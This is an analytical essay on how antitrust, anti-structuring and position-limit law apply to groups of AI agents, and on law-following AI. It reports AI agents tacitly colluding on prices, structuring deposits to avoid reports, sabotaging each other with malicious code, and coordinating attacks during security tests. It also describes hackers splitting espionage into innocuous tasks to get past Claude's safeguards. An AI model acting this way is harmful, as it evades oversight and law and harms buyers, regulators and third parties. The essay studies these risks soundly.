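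But the shops would not break the law merely by using that software. AB 325 bans using or distributing a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy. It also bans users and distributors of such an algorithm from coercing anyone to adopt the prices it recommends. Two shops that independently decided to buy the software would have done neither. If each shop had built its own software, they would not be using a common pricing algorithm.

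The ban on coercion could nevertheless apply to some suppliers that a hub-and-spoke claim would miss, because it does not require a rim, meaning an agreement among the supplier's customers. For example, a supplier might be liable if it threatened to cut off a shop for overriding its prices. It is less clear whether scoring customers on their overrides, as the Atlantic City guests say Cendyn did, would count as coercion.

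New York's law covers only residential rents but comes closer to banning the software itself. Since December 2025 it has applied to programs that collect rents or similar information from two or more landlords, process that information and recommend rents or other lease terms. A landlord who knowingly or recklessly sets rents based on those recommendations can be liable even without communicating with another landlord.

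The New York law makes no exception for public information, so it might apply to a landlord whose AI agent reads competitors' advertisements and recommends a rent, even if no competitor uses the same agent. That depends on whether a court would treat reading an advertisement as collecting information from another landlord. If it would, the law covers some independent conduct that Section 1 does not prohibit, but it also restricts an ordinary way for landlords to compete.

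### Is the developer of a shared model a hub?

The hotel and rent cases concern software built to set prices in one industry. Suppose instead that the kettle shops' agents come from different suppliers but run on the same general-purpose language model, whose developer receives no data from either shop. Both agents settle on €36. No appeals court has decided whether the developer in such a case could be the hub of a conspiracy.

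A lawyer for the shops would first argue that there was no rim, meaning no agreement among the competitors themselves. In the Atlantic City case, the guests claimed that each casino knew its competitors used the software and supplied data to it. The kettle shops may not know which model their own agents run on, let alone their competitor's. If they didn't know they shared an adviser, it is hard to see how they could have agreed to follow it.

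Knowing that competitors use the same software would not be enough on its own to show an agreement either. The Ninth Circuit said that hotels could independently choose Cendyn's software even if they knew their competitors used it. If knowledge were enough, a firm would have to avoid any supplier it knew a competitor used, even if the alternatives were worse. That would be especially hard with leading AI models, because most markets have more sellers than there are developers of such models.

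The Third Circuit was also careful not to condemn shared tools in general. The International Center for Law & Economics, which supported the casinos, had asked whether petrol stations would break the law by using Excel spreadsheets with the same pricing formulas, and the court called its warning "well taken". The court distinguished Rainmaker, which according to the guests acted as a single decision-maker for most of the market, from software that businesses use separately and independently. Two copies of a language model, each with its own instructions and data, look more like the spreadsheets than Rainmaker.

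A lawyer for the kettle buyers would answer that a spreadsheet only applies a formula its user chose. A shop that tells an agent to earn as much as possible leaves the choice of strategy to the model. If both agents run on the same model, the same system determines how each shop responds to a price cut. The Third Circuit described the goal of competition law as preserving "independent centers of decision-making", and the buyers could argue that the two shops share a single one.

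Agents that run on the same model could even coordinate without communicating. Suppose each agent concludes that the other shop's agent runs on the same model and will choose the same price. It then has to compare only the cases in which both shops charge the same price, and the most profitable of those is €36. The two agents could therefore reach the monopoly price on the first day, before learning anything from each other's behaviour. This is speculative, and the experiments with mixed models gave no clear sign that variety alone would keep prices down.

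The buyers could also point out that the Third Circuit cared more about what software does than what it is called. It quoted Maureen Ohlhausen, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who asked whether "a guy named Bob" could collect every firm's confidential pricing strategy and then tell them all how to price. If Bob can't do it, she said, an algorithm probably can't either. But her example is about someone who has every firm's secrets. It doesn't describe an ordinary consultant who advises two shops separately and tells neither anything about the other.

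Under current law, the shops have the better argument. A shared model may explain why two agents behave alike, but it doesn't show that their owners agreed. The Ninth Circuit left open the question of binding delegation, which helps the buyers somewhat because the shops let their agents set prices without approval. But each shop delegated its pricing separately, and a court would still need a reason to judge the two delegations together.

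The answer could change if the developer did more than supply the model. If it advertised the model to shops as a way for all of them to avoid price wars, and they signed up knowing their competitors had seen the same offer, the case would resemble *Interstate Circuit*. A supplier that builds pricing agents on the model could become a hub in the same way, even if the developer knew nothing about it.

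The answer could also change if the developer did receive the shops' data. An agent's logs contain its owner's costs, sales and pricing plans. If a developer trained its next model on logs from competing shops, that model might carry information from one shop to another, although less directly than software that looks up a competitor's current prices. PYMNTS's *The Antitrust Landscape for Algorithmic Pricing* notes that courts and regulators may treat training on competitors' data differently from using it to generate a recommendation. The RealPage settlement allows training on competitors' nonpublic data once it is at least 12 months old. But RealPage knew it was collecting rent data, while a developer that trains on millions of business conversations might not know that they include two competitors' pricing plans.

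## What changes when all the agents serve one owner?

Suppose a company buys both kettle shops and keeps an agent in each. It tells the agents to charge €36, and they exchange messages to make sure neither charges less. This would be price-fixing if the shops had rival owners, but under a single owner it is ordinary management, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement between separate firms.

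In *Copperweld Corp. et al. v. Independence Tube Corp* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether a parent company and a subsidiary it wholly owns are separate enough to conspire. Copperweld had bought Regal, a maker of steel tubing, and made it a subsidiary. When a former Regal executive ordered a mill to start a competing business, Copperweld sent the mill's supplier a warning letter, and the supplier backed out. The new company found another supplier but opened nine months late. A jury decided that Copperweld and Regal had conspired with each other and awarded about $2.5 million in damages, which were tripled under competition law.

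The Court reversed the judgment, holding that a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary can't conspire under Section 1 because they have "a complete unity of interest". It compared them to a team of horses with a single driver. A company's officers and its internal divisions can't conspire with each other either, because their coordination doesn't combine economic power that previously served different interests.

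This reasoning extends to a company with a thousand agents. They can share cost data, divide up customers and settle on prices, and Section 1 treats all of it as one firm's conduct. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a simulated market in which three to eight agents sold goods bought at the same wholesale price. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they matched each other's prices to the penny on a public listings board. Each agent was maximising its own profit, so the agents represent rival firms, whose agreement on minimum prices would be illegal. If they had all been selling for one company, the same messages would have been lawful.

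The U.S. Supreme Court admitted that this leaves a gap, since one large firm can restrain trade exactly as much as two firms acting together. It thought Congress had left the gap deliberately, because a company might compete less vigorously if courts could review every internal decision. Justice Stevens, dissenting, accepted that affiliated companies rarely compete with each other, so a price agreement between them removes little competition. But Copperweld and Regal had tried to keep a newcomer out, and he would have let courts ask whether that was reasonable.

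His distinction matters for groups of agents. When one owner uses a thousand agents to set its prices, they replace no competition that would otherwise exist. But if each agent discourages one supplier from dealing with a new rival, the agents may prevent competition. Section 1 doesn't apply in either case, though the rival may have a claim under other laws. In *Copperweld* itself, the jury separately found that Copperweld had wrongly interfered with the contract for the mill.

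### Whose interests do the agents serve?

Separate owners don't become a single firm just by setting up a company together. In *American Needle, Inc. v. National Football League* (2010), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a company that the league's 32 teams had set up to license their logos. The company gave Reebok an exclusive ten-year licence for team headwear and refused to renew the licence of a smaller manufacturer, American Needle. The teams argued that they were one enterprise when they licensed logos. The Court unanimously disagreed. Its test was whether the arrangement joined "separate economic actors pursuing separate economic interests", and the teams had separate owners and could have competed to sell their licences. The licences were not automatically illegal, but a court could examine whether they were reasonable.

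The number of agents therefore doesn't affect whether Section 1 applies. If two rival kettle shops set up a joint company whose single agent sets both shops' prices, Section 1 applies because that agent serves two sets of interests. If one owner runs two kettle brands and rewards each brand's agent only for that brand's sales, the agents may compete fiercely, but the profits still go to the one owner, who can end the competition at any time. A software supplier that runs a thousand agents for a thousand customers doesn't count as the agents' single owner.

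Partial ownership is harder to judge. *Copperweld* dealt only with wholly owned subsidiaries and expressly left other cases open. If a company owns all of one kettle shop and 60 per cent of another, the other investors in the second shop might prefer it to undercut the first.

### When a monopolist's acts count together

Under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, a monopolist or near-monopolist breaks the law only if it has gained or protected its position by shutting out competitors rather than by selling a better product. It can't always defend itself by showing that each of its acts was minor.

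The usual authority is *Continental Ore Co. v. Union Carbide & Carbon Corp.* (1962), in which a seller of vanadium, a metal used in steel, accused larger companies of driving it out of business in several ways. An appeals court had examined each complaint as if it were a separate lawsuit and found each too weak. The Supreme Court told the appeals court to consider the evidence as a whole. That case involved an alleged conspiracy, but lower courts have since taken the same approach to single firms.

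Suppose a company makes 80 per cent of a country's kettles and uses 500 agents to negotiate with retailers. Each agent persuades a different retailer to stock no other brand. Each retailer sells 0.1 per cent of the country's kettles, so no single contract noticeably harms a competing manufacturer. Together, the contracts shut that manufacturer out of half the market. A court would consider their combined effect, even if each agent knew only about its own retailer.

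A court has a reason to add up these contracts that the Ninth Circuit lacked when it refused to add up the Las Vegas hotels' software licences. A licence left each hotel free to compete for guests, whereas each exclusive contract takes one retailer away from competing manufacturers, so five hundred of them together can restrain competition substantially even if each has only a small effect.

Courts are more reluctant to find a violation when competition law allows each individual act. In *Pacific Bell v. linkLine* (2009), internet providers complained that a telephone company charged them too much for access to its lines and charged its own internet customers too little for the providers to compete. The Supreme Court held that competition law did not require the company to sell them access and that the providers had not shown its retail price to be unlawfully low. It therefore rejected the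 claim that the two prices were unlawful in combination. Section 2 also does not forbid a lawful monopolist from charging a high price, so the company that owns both kettle shops can keep charging €36. The authorities had their best chance to prevent that price when the company bought the second shop.

### Cash deposits below the reporting threshold

Some rules outside competition law count one owner's acts together, regardless of its market share. US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government. Suppose a company that runs launderettes has $24,000 in cash, and three of its agents each book a courier to deposit $8,000. Each deposit is below the threshold, but the total is above it.

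Treasury regulations require the bank to treat several cash deposits as one if it knows they are for the same person and they total more than $10,000 in a business day. The company could avoid this rule by using three banks, or one bank on three different days. But 31 U.S.C. § 5324 forbids customers from structuring, which means splitting up transactions "for the purpose of evading" the report. Structuring is an offence even if the company earned the money honestly and could legally have made any one of the deposits by itself.

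| How the company deposits $24,000 | Must a bank report it? | Has the company broken § 5324? |
|---|---|---|
| One agent deposits all of it. | Yes | No |
| Three launderettes each deposit their own $8,000 at the same bank on the same day. | Yes, if the bank knows that the deposits are for one company | No |
| Three launderettes each deposit their own $8,000 at the nearest bank, and the banks are different. | No | No |
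| Three agents take $8,000 each to different banks so that no bank files a report. | No | Yes |

The last two rows describe the same deposits made for different purposes. Prosecutors once also had to prove that the defendant knew it was illegal to split up transactions to avoid a report. The Supreme Court held this in 1994 in the case of Waldemar Ratzlaf, a gambler who owed a Reno casino $160,000 and went from bank to bank buying cashier's cheques for just under $10,000 each. Congress changed the law within the year. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual 2033 Structuring*, prosecutors now need to prove only that the defendant acted for the purpose of evading the report.

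With human customers, prosecutors often have to infer the purpose from the pattern of deposits. An owner's instructions to its agents, and the agents' logs, could be more direct evidence, and they predate the deposits. The timing is useful because, as Großmann (2026) argues in a different context in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, almost any harmful result can later pass as unintended unless someone establishes, independently of the result, what the system was meant to do.

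### Holdings that count together

Some rules apply regardless of purpose. In US futures markets, position limits restrict how many contracts a trader can hold, partly to stop anyone from buying so much of a commodity that they can dictate its price. Suppose the limit is 1,000 contracts and a company's ten agents hold 150 each. The company holds 1,500 and is over the limit, although each agent is far below it.

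The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which sets the federal limits, generally adds up the positions in all the accounts that a person controls or owns at least 10 per cent of. Companies under common ownership can ask for their positions to count separately, but only if they trade independently. Among other conditions, they must not know each other's trading decisions and must use separately developed trading systems. Ten copies of the same agent would have difficulty meeting that last condition, even if they never exchanged a message.

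Disclosure rules for shares work similarly. An investor who controls more than 5 per cent of a listed US company's voting shares must normally say so publicly, which warns other shareholders that someone may be trying to gain control. If 40 agents each buy 0.2 per cent for the same investment fund, the fund controls 8 per cent of the votes and has to disclose it.

Both rules can also combine the holdings of different owners, but only when those owners have something like an agreement. The CFTC adds up the positions of traders who act under an express or implied understanding, and the share rules add up the holdings of investors who act as a group. Agents that independently buy the same shares for 40 different funds would not trigger the disclosure rule.

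### Who has to know?

A position limit applies even if nobody at the company has added up the contracts. Other rules depend on what a company knows, and in a company with many agents, it's possible that no single person or agent has all the relevant facts.

The leading US case is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1st Cir. 1987). On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000. The bank did not report the withdrawals, and prosecutors charged it with wilfully failing to do so. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting rule, a second knew another and a third knew the rest, then the bank knew all of it. The jury convicted the bank, and the appeals court approved the instruction. It reasoned that companies divide up knowledge as they divide up work,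 so a company's knowledge is the sum of what its employees know.

This collective-knowledge doctrine fits AI agents well. Suppose the launderette company makes its three deposits at different branches of one bank on the same day, and the bank uses agents too. An agent at each branch records an $8,000 deposit, another keeps the list of which accounts belong to which customer, and another holds the reporting rules. No single agent has enough information to tell that a report is due, but under the instruction in *Bank of New England*, the bank is treated as knowing it.

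Critics object that the doctrine can make a company guilty even though nobody in it did anything wrong. In a 1997 article, *The Mythology of Aggregate Corporate Knowledge*, the lawyers Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein argued that courts had misread the case, and that it was really about a bank that had deliberately avoided learning the truth. Some courts have refused to extend the doctrine. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.*, a 2010 case about false claims for government money, a federal appeals court held that the government could not prove a guilty state of mind by combining different employees' innocent knowledge.

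These objections are somewhat weaker when the employees are programs. It may be unfair to say that a bank knows what three tellers in different towns would have worked out if they had talked. Agents, however, usually keep logs on systems their owner controls, and the owner can search all of them in seconds. An owner can just as easily keep agents apart and delete their logs, but a court might treat a deliberate effort not to find out as knowledge.

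A court can add three deposits of $8,000 together to get $24,000, but it can't combine three innocent reasons for making them into a guilty one. The jury in *Bank of New England* still had to find that the bank acted wilfully, either because an employee did or because the bank as an institution was flagrantly indifferent to its duties. In *United States v. LBS Bank-New York* (1990), a federal trial court in Pennsylvania held that a company can have the combined knowledge of its employees but not a combined intent. So collective knowledge may help to prove that a bank should have filed a report, but it does little to prove that the customer split the money to avoid one.

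### When nobody ordered the split

If the launderette owner tells three agents to deposit $8,000 each so that no bank files a report, the case is simple because the purpose is the owner's. It doesn't matter that each agent knew only about its own deposit.

Now suppose the owner tells a coordinating agent only to get the cash into the bank with as little delay and paperwork as possible. The agent writes in its log that deposits above $10,000 lead to a report, and sends three agents with $8,000 each. The agent has made the plan that § 5324 forbids, but the statute applies to persons, and an AI agent is not a legal person. US courts often hold a company criminally liable for what its employees do at work, if they act at least partly for the company's benefit. If a court treated the agent like an employee, the log would show that the purpose was to avoid the report. If it treated the agent as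 a tool, it would have to find a human who wanted to avoid the report, and there may not be one. US courts have not settled whether to treat an agent as an employee or a tool.

A civil case from Singapore, *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), shows one possible approach. Because of a fault at a trading platform, trading software had exchanged cryptocurrencies at an extremely large profit, and the court had to decide whether the software's owner knew about the other side's mistake. To decide this, the court looked at what the programmer had known and expected. But that software always gave the same output for the same input, whereas an agent that devises its own plan may do something its programmer never considered.

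The system may also contain no forbidden purpose. Each of the three agents might separately learn that small deposits clear faster, and never record anything about reports. The government loses the same information, but the company has probably not broken § 5324. This changes if the owner notices the pattern, understands that it prevents reports, and keeps it going for that reason.

### How groups of agents under one owner behave

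There is some evidence that groups of agents do things a single agent would not. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares groups with single agents on 12 tasks, using the same language model for both. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and their main experiments used its model Claude Opus 4.1.

In ten of the tasks, a simulated consultancy had to write a business proposal, such as one to increase a bank's profits from loans. The researchers based these tasks on cases brought by ten US federal agencies, so the tempting solution in each resembled conduct that a regulator had called unlawful. In the groups, managers, specialists and interns emailed each other, while the single agent had to imagine such a discussion before writing its proposal. The other two tasks were to write software. One program recommended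 news articles and could gain views by choosing false stories. The other decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treatment cost eight times as much as sending the patient home.

On average, the groups did better than single agents on the business goals and worse on ethics. Human raters scored a sample of the groups' proposals at 0.38 for ethics, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the single agents' proposals at 0.72. Single agents refused to write a proposal more often, but refusals explained only about a fifth of the difference in the automated scores. These scores measured how closely a proposal followed principles that Anthropic publishes for its models. They don't show how often a group would have broken the law.

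Shen and colleagues read the agents' messages to find out what had gone wrong. A manager agent would divide the job into narrow parts, and any limit it didn't write into a part tended to disappear. Agents with a broad role often raised ethical concerns, but agents with a narrow one, such as making financial projections, did not. Some agents ignored these warnings and then stopped emailing the agents that had sent them. In one software run, an agent wrote a balanced method for ranking news and then approved another agent's plan to maximise misinformation. A company that used such a group could find it hard to deny knowing about the problem, since the warnings would be in its own records.

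The effect depends heavily on the model. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consultancy tasks and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the sepsis task, but it stayed at 0.14 in the news task. Two OpenAI models had no consistent gap, though for one, GPT-4.1, this was partly because the single agents also scored poorly. Better training of individual models can evidently help, but an owner can't assume it has worked without testing the group.

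Anthropic's study of interacting agents also reports that copies of one model tend to make the same choice at the same time. When 30 agents began building a game together, 18 of them gave their first code branch the same name. Matching names are harmless, but in another experiment, agents sharing a system that could handle only a limited number of jobs flooded it with automated requests. In one run, it received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. Each agent was doing its job, but together they made the system almost useless. A single owner could fix this by limiting how often each agent may send requests.

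But agents with the same owner can work against each other. In the same study, Anthropic asked three copies of a model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. The copies began to sabotage each other's work, in some cases with malicious code. Nearly all runs with one model, Mythos 5, ended in a truce, but in most runs with two older models the conflict ended by force or didn't end. The law would still treat the agents as one firm, because in *Copperweld* the U.S. Supreme Court relied on the parent's power to take control at any moment, not on how well its parts cooperate.

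Outside such experiments, the best-known cases involve computer crime. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a review by Anderson that the Cooperative AI Foundation published in August 2026, discusses three. In the first, OpenAI's agents coordinated an attack on another company, Hugging Face, during a security test. In the second, also during a security test, copies of an Anthropic model coordinated through public websites, and the model pressed the maintainer of an outside software project to accept malicious code. In the third, a hacking group used Claude for espionage by dividing the work into tasks that looked harmless and giving them to separate agents.

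The hackers' method is close to structuring. Each agent saw an innocuous part of the work, and Anthropic's safeguards failed to detect the whole operation. But people had chosen both the goal and how to divide the work, so a guilty purpose is easy to find. In the two security tests, no owner had ordered the attack. Some OpenAI agents cited other agents' participation as a reason to continue, which suggests that the group made matters worse. Anderson cautions that the agents probably found the others' messages only because they were already looking for ways to cheat on the test, and that OpenAI had switched off its monitoring and was using models less likely to refuse hacking tasks.

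These incidents involved breaking into a company's systems, which is illegal even for a single agent, so they are poor evidence about individually legal acts. They do show that agents under one owner can carry out a joint plan that the owner never gave them.

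## Can agents that obey the law prevent the combined harm?

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) sets out a detailed proposal for law-following agents, which refuse to break the law even for their owners. It contrasts them with "AI henchmen", which are just as loyal but break the law whenever the gain to their owners outweighs the likely penalty.

In a speech in Berlin in March 2017, Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, told companies to build pricing algorithms that comply with competition law by design. She wanted the algorithms to turn down offers to collude, like a better-behaved version of HAL, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. This is the easy case for a law-following agent, because there is an offer to refuse.

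### What the proposal asks for

The law currently places duties on people and organisations, but not on AI agents. O'Keefe and colleagues propose making agents "legal actors", their term for anything that has legal duties, whether or not it has rights. They answer the objection that an agent is only a tool by comparing it to a knife. We blame the attacker for a stabbing, not the knife, but if a knife could detect that its owner was about to commit murder and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. Developers and owners would remain responsible for their agents, and would also have to ensure that those agents follow the law.

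The new proposal relies on language models, which can read statutes and judgments directly, whereas many earlier writers assumed that programmers would have to translate each law into code. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, note that GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in 2025.

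The agents would not have to obey every law perfectly. O'Keefe and colleagues think the core of criminal, constitutional and tort law (which covers civil wrongs such as negligence) matters much more than specialised rules. They might also let an agent do some things that could turn out to be illegal. They leave open which laws to include. The ban on price-fixing would probably be included, since price-fixing is a crime in the United States, but limits on futures holdings might not be.

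The workshop report gives four reasons for agents to follow the law instead of moral values. Democratic legislatures have a better claim to set limits than a company that writes moral principles for its own model. Everyone can find the law in a small set of recognised sources, such as statutes and court decisions. Legal prohibitions are usually more precise than moral ones. Finally, courts can settle disagreements about what a law means. For example, two townspeople might never agree on whether €36 is a greedy price for a kettle, but a court can decide whether the shops agreed to charge it.

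The case for designing agents to obey the law is strongest in government. An agent doesn't fear prison or losing its job, so the law has to influence it through its owner, but US law often shields governments and officials from lawsuits. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prison warden who punishes a prisoner by forging a doctor's note and stopping the medicine that protects the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden, and the state will probably pay the damages. If the warden is an AI agent and the law shields the state, the prisoner may have nobody to sue. A would-be dictator also needs soldiers and officials who will carry out illegal orders, and AI agents willing to break the law would fill those roles.

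O'Keefe and colleagues are unsure when the law should require law-following agents outside such high-stakes settings. Workshop participants disagreed about whether the threat of lawsuits would be enough to control private companies' agents, but few denied that it would deter government AI agents less than it deters human officials. A shop's pricing agent is therefore not the proposal's main target. But AI companies already instruct their general-purpose models to obey the law, and a shop could use one of these models to set prices, so the effect of obedience in a market still matters.

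The proposal also assumes, for simplicity, one agent with one owner. O'Keefe and colleagues say in a footnote that arrangements with several owners or with subagents are perhaps more likely in reality. In one of their two cautionary tales, a US president orders a team of military AI agents to assassinate an election rival, and the team hacks the rival's self-driving campaign bus and steers it off a bridge. Although this example involves several agents, they share a single commander and the order is plainly illegal, so any agent that knows the order has grounds to refuse.

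More than forty scholars discussed the proposal at a workshop in Cambridge in August 2025. Their report covers liability, automated legal reasoning, mental states and the law of war, among other topics, but has no section on what many law-abiding agents might do together. It comes closest when it suggests that an agent serves a network of people with conflicting interests instead of one owner.

### An offer to fix prices

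Suppose one kettle shop's agent messages the other shop's agent, offering to charge €36 from Monday if the other does the same. The second shop's only instruction to its agent is to maximize profit. A henchman would weigh the extra €64 a day against the likely fine. A law-following agent would refuse, because accepting would be an illegal way to carry out a legal order. Two shops can't fix a price unless both agree, so one law-following agent is enough to prevent the deal.

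Ignoring the message is not enough to refuse the offer. If the agent says nothing and then charges €36 on Monday, a court might conclude that it had accepted, much as the Supreme Court did with the film distributors in *Interstate Circuit*. In the EU, the *Eturas* judgment suggests that the agent should object openly or report the offer. A careful agent would reject the offer, tell its owner and record how it chose its next price.

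One agent's refusal to fix prices achieves less when there are more sellers. If three of four kettle shops use henchmen, those three can still fix their prices. The fourth shop's agent will probably then find that it earns more by also raising its price. It can do this legally because it has agreed to nothing and is only responding to what its competitors charge.

### High prices without an agreement

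Now suppose the agents exchange no messages, and their prices have crept up to €36. A law-following agent could decide whether it may keep charging that price by predicting how a court would rule, a method that O'Keefe and colleagues discuss in the workshop report. In the United States the prediction is easy because tacit collusion is lawful. The agent therefore has no legal reason to lower its price, and it keeps charging €36.

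Sincere respect for the law would make no difference. *Law-Following AI* contrasts two attitudes to the law. Oliver Wendell Holmes, a US judge, described a "bad man" who cares about the law only because of its consequences for him. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart described people who accept legal rules as standards for their own conduct. O'Keefe and colleagues want agents to have the second attitude. The difference matters when an agent could break a law undetected, but no law forbids the €36 price here, so both kinds of agent charge it.

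Obeying the law might even push agents towards tacit collusion. An agent that seeks high profits but rules out agreements has a reason to look for other ways to keep prices high, and it can use its knowledge of competition law to choose legally safe ones. It would avoid contact with its rival and record an independent reason for each price. Buyers would still benefit from the agents' obedience if tacit collusion were harder to sustain than an agreement, which is likely when there are many sellers. But two kettle shops may be able to keep prices just as high without an agreement.

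The agent's answer depends on where it works. New York's rent law can apply even if no landlord has agreed to anything, and in the EU an authority might treat a €36 price as an abuse by two jointly dominant shops. In such places, the agent would have to decide how much legal risk to take.

Such designs generally depend on the law's content. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, survey legal alignment, which tries to build legal rules, concepts and methods of interpretation into AI systems. They think this could work better against collusion than relying only on case-by-case enforcement, "provided the legal system targets the underlying conduct of concern". US law targets agreements, so the condition holds for explicit collusion but not for tacit collusion.

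### One plan split into lawful tasks

An owner with several agents can also hide an illegal plan from all of them. Suppose an official wants to punish a journalist with a tax audit, which would be illegal. The official asks one agent to list people in the journalist's district with irregular freelance income. A second agent ranks the list using a formula from the official, and a third sends audit letters to the first five people, including the journalist. Each of these tasks is ordinary work in a tax office.

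An agent could refuse only if it knew both what the other agents were doing and why. The third agent sees five names. If it also saw the formula, it might notice that the formula fits the journalist suspiciously well. But a formula written in good faith can put a journalist at the top of a list by chance, so the agent would still need evidence of the official's purpose. Cash deposits below the reporting threshold are likewise illegal only if someone has split them up to avoid a report.

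O'Keefe and colleagues suggest several ways to decide what an agent knows or intends. One is to treat an agent as knowing whatever information someone has entered into it. If that were the only rule, the official could keep every agent innocent by telling each one as little as possible.

They also suggest that agents could follow some laws without any inquiry into mental states. A person commits fraud only by making a false statement knowingly or recklessly, but an agent could be built never to make a false statement when it tries to obtain someone's property. This works for fraud because businesses have no legitimate need for false statements. When a harmful task is split up, however, each separate act is useful, so forbidding the acts would also block legitimate work. A tax office, for example, needs agents that can send audit letters.

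Someone still has to divide the plan into tasks. If the official gives the whole plan to a coordinating agent, that agent has enough information to refuse. The official can avoid this by writing the separate tasks personally, as the hackers did when they used Claude for espionage. Law-following agents therefore wouldn't make such plans impossible, but they would make them slower and more laborious, which is a useful obstacle when a plan needs thousands of steps.

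### A limit on the total

Suppose ten agents run factories on a lake. The law lets each discharge 1 unit of waste a day, and the fish start to die when the total exceeds 8. If every agent obeys the law but uses its full allowance, the total is 10. Lowering each agent's limit to 0.8 units solves the problem without changing the agents.

| Number of agents | Limit for each agent | Total if all use their full limit | Result |
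|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | The fish die. |
| 10 | 0.8 | 8 | The fish survive. |
| 15 | 0.8 | 12 | The fish die. |
| 5 | 0.8 | 4 | The fish survive, but the factories could safely discharge twice as much. |

The last two rows show that a limit of 0.8 is safe for ten agents but not for fifteen, so it matters how the law divides the total. If the limit applied to each agent instead of each factory, an owner could raise its allowance by starting another copy of its agent. A limit low enough to be safe for any number of agents would leave small groups with far less than they could safely use.

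The arithmetic gives a general test. Let the agents' individual limits be c₁, c₂ and so on up to cₙ, and let T be the largest harmless total. Obedience by every agent guarantees a harmless result only if

c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ ≤ T.

For harms that don't simply add up, obeying the law is enough to prevent the harm only if no combination of permitted acts can cause it. Each agent's compliance keeps the group within its limit only if the law has turned that limit into duties for the individual agents.

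If every firm obeys US competition law, there is no explicit collusion, because each firm has a duty not to agree on prices. The law on split deposits also prevents the combined harm if everyone obeys it, but the duty it imposes depends on the purpose of the split, which an agent doing a small part of the job can't see. The law doesn't prevent tacit collusion, because it allows each kettle shop to charge €36 and watch its rival, even though these acts can harm buyers when combined.

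### Could agents look beyond their own acts?

A defender of law-following agents might reply that the agents should interpret laws according to their purpose. Kolt and colleagues worry that agents will follow the wording of laws while defeating their purpose, and suggest training agents in accepted methods of legal reasoning. An agent that interprets laws this way might refuse to send the audit letters once it noticed the odd formula, because rules about selecting taxpayers exist to keep audits impartial.

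This reply is less convincing for tacit collusion. An agent might reason that competition law exists to protect buyers, that €36 harms buyers, and that it should therefore charge less. But US courts have rejected that argument, partly because they doubt that anyone could define the lawful price. An agent that refused to charge €36 would be acting on its own view of good policy, and the four reasons for preferring law to morality would not support that refusal. No legislature would have chosen the agent's rule, and the agent would be overriding the courts that are supposed to settle what the law means.

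Agents could also judge their owner's conduct as a whole instead of only their own acts. This suits the one-owner cases well. In the earlier futures example, each agent could check a shared record before it trades and stop when the company reaches its position limit. Company law similarly requires directors to watch for illegal acts by others in the company as well as obey the law themselves, as O'Keefe and colleagues point out. A law-following agent could have a duty to check its owner's records before it acts. An owner then could not keep the agent ignorant by leaving things out of its instructions.

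A shared record has drawbacks, though. If a company gives every agent access to all its business, someone who hacks one agent can see more of the company's secrets. Companies with a common owner could also lose the right to have their futures holdings counted separately, because that right depends on their trading independently.

Agents with rival owners could make the harm worse by trying to prevent it. To work out whether their combined conduct harms buyers, the kettle agents would need to share costs, sales and pricing plans. Courts treat such exchanges as possible evidence of a conspiracy, and the agents could use the same information to keep prices up more effectively. The factories on the lake could share their discharge figures more safely, since those reveal little about prices. But each agent would still have no legal reason to discharge less than its permitted unit, and its owner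 would bear the cost if it did.

Another possible reply is that law-following agents should deal only with each other. Kolt and colleagues discuss identifying and registering AI systems and certifying that they follow the law. If marketplaces checked these certificates, owners with an agent that would break the law for them would find fewer agents to conspire with, and couldn't easily pass the illegal part of a plan to someone else's agent.

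But the kettle agents don't deal with each other. Each deals with its own customers and reads a public price list. Two certified agents could reach €36 as easily as two uncertified ones, and perhaps more easily, since each could better predict the other's behaviour. One shop may usually choose its own trading partners, but an agreement among competing sellers to shut out everyone without a certificate could itself break competition law.

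Kolt and colleagues make a more modest claim, that legal alignment is a "lower bound". They mean that AI systems should at least obey the law, except when it is grossly unjust, and that safe and ethical behaviour often requires more. This standard is hard to dispute for a single agent, but agents that each meet it can still cause harm together. In the first row of the table, for example, the fish died even though all ten agents obeyed the law.

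Kolt and colleagues accept part of this point. They write that human laws may be inadequate for acts that are harmless when people do them but harmful at the speed or scale of AI, and they insist that legal alignment can't replace regulating companies. They also suggest that human laws could slow agents down enough for people to notice trouble and step in. That could help when automated traders all sell at once. It would help less with prices, because sellers are mostly free to change them as often as they like, and even slow sellers can keep prices high, as in the earlier example of a firm that repriced only twice a year.

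### What would a non-colluding agent charge?

Suppose the owner of a kettle shop tells the shop's agent to avoid tacit collusion. The instruction could mean at least three things. If it means that the agent must ignore its rival's price, the agent may still charge the high price of €36, for instance because it misreads demand. If it means that the agent must not punish price cuts, the agent can keep its price high for as long as its rival does. The price reliably falls only if the instruction means that the agent must charge what it would if it were competing.

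The agent could follow that reading by always choosing the price that earns the most today, given its rival's current price. In the kettle market, that price is €21 plus a quarter of the rival's price. If both agents follow this rule from a starting price of €36, they charge €30 the next day, then €28.50, then about €28.13, and soon reach the competitive price of €28.

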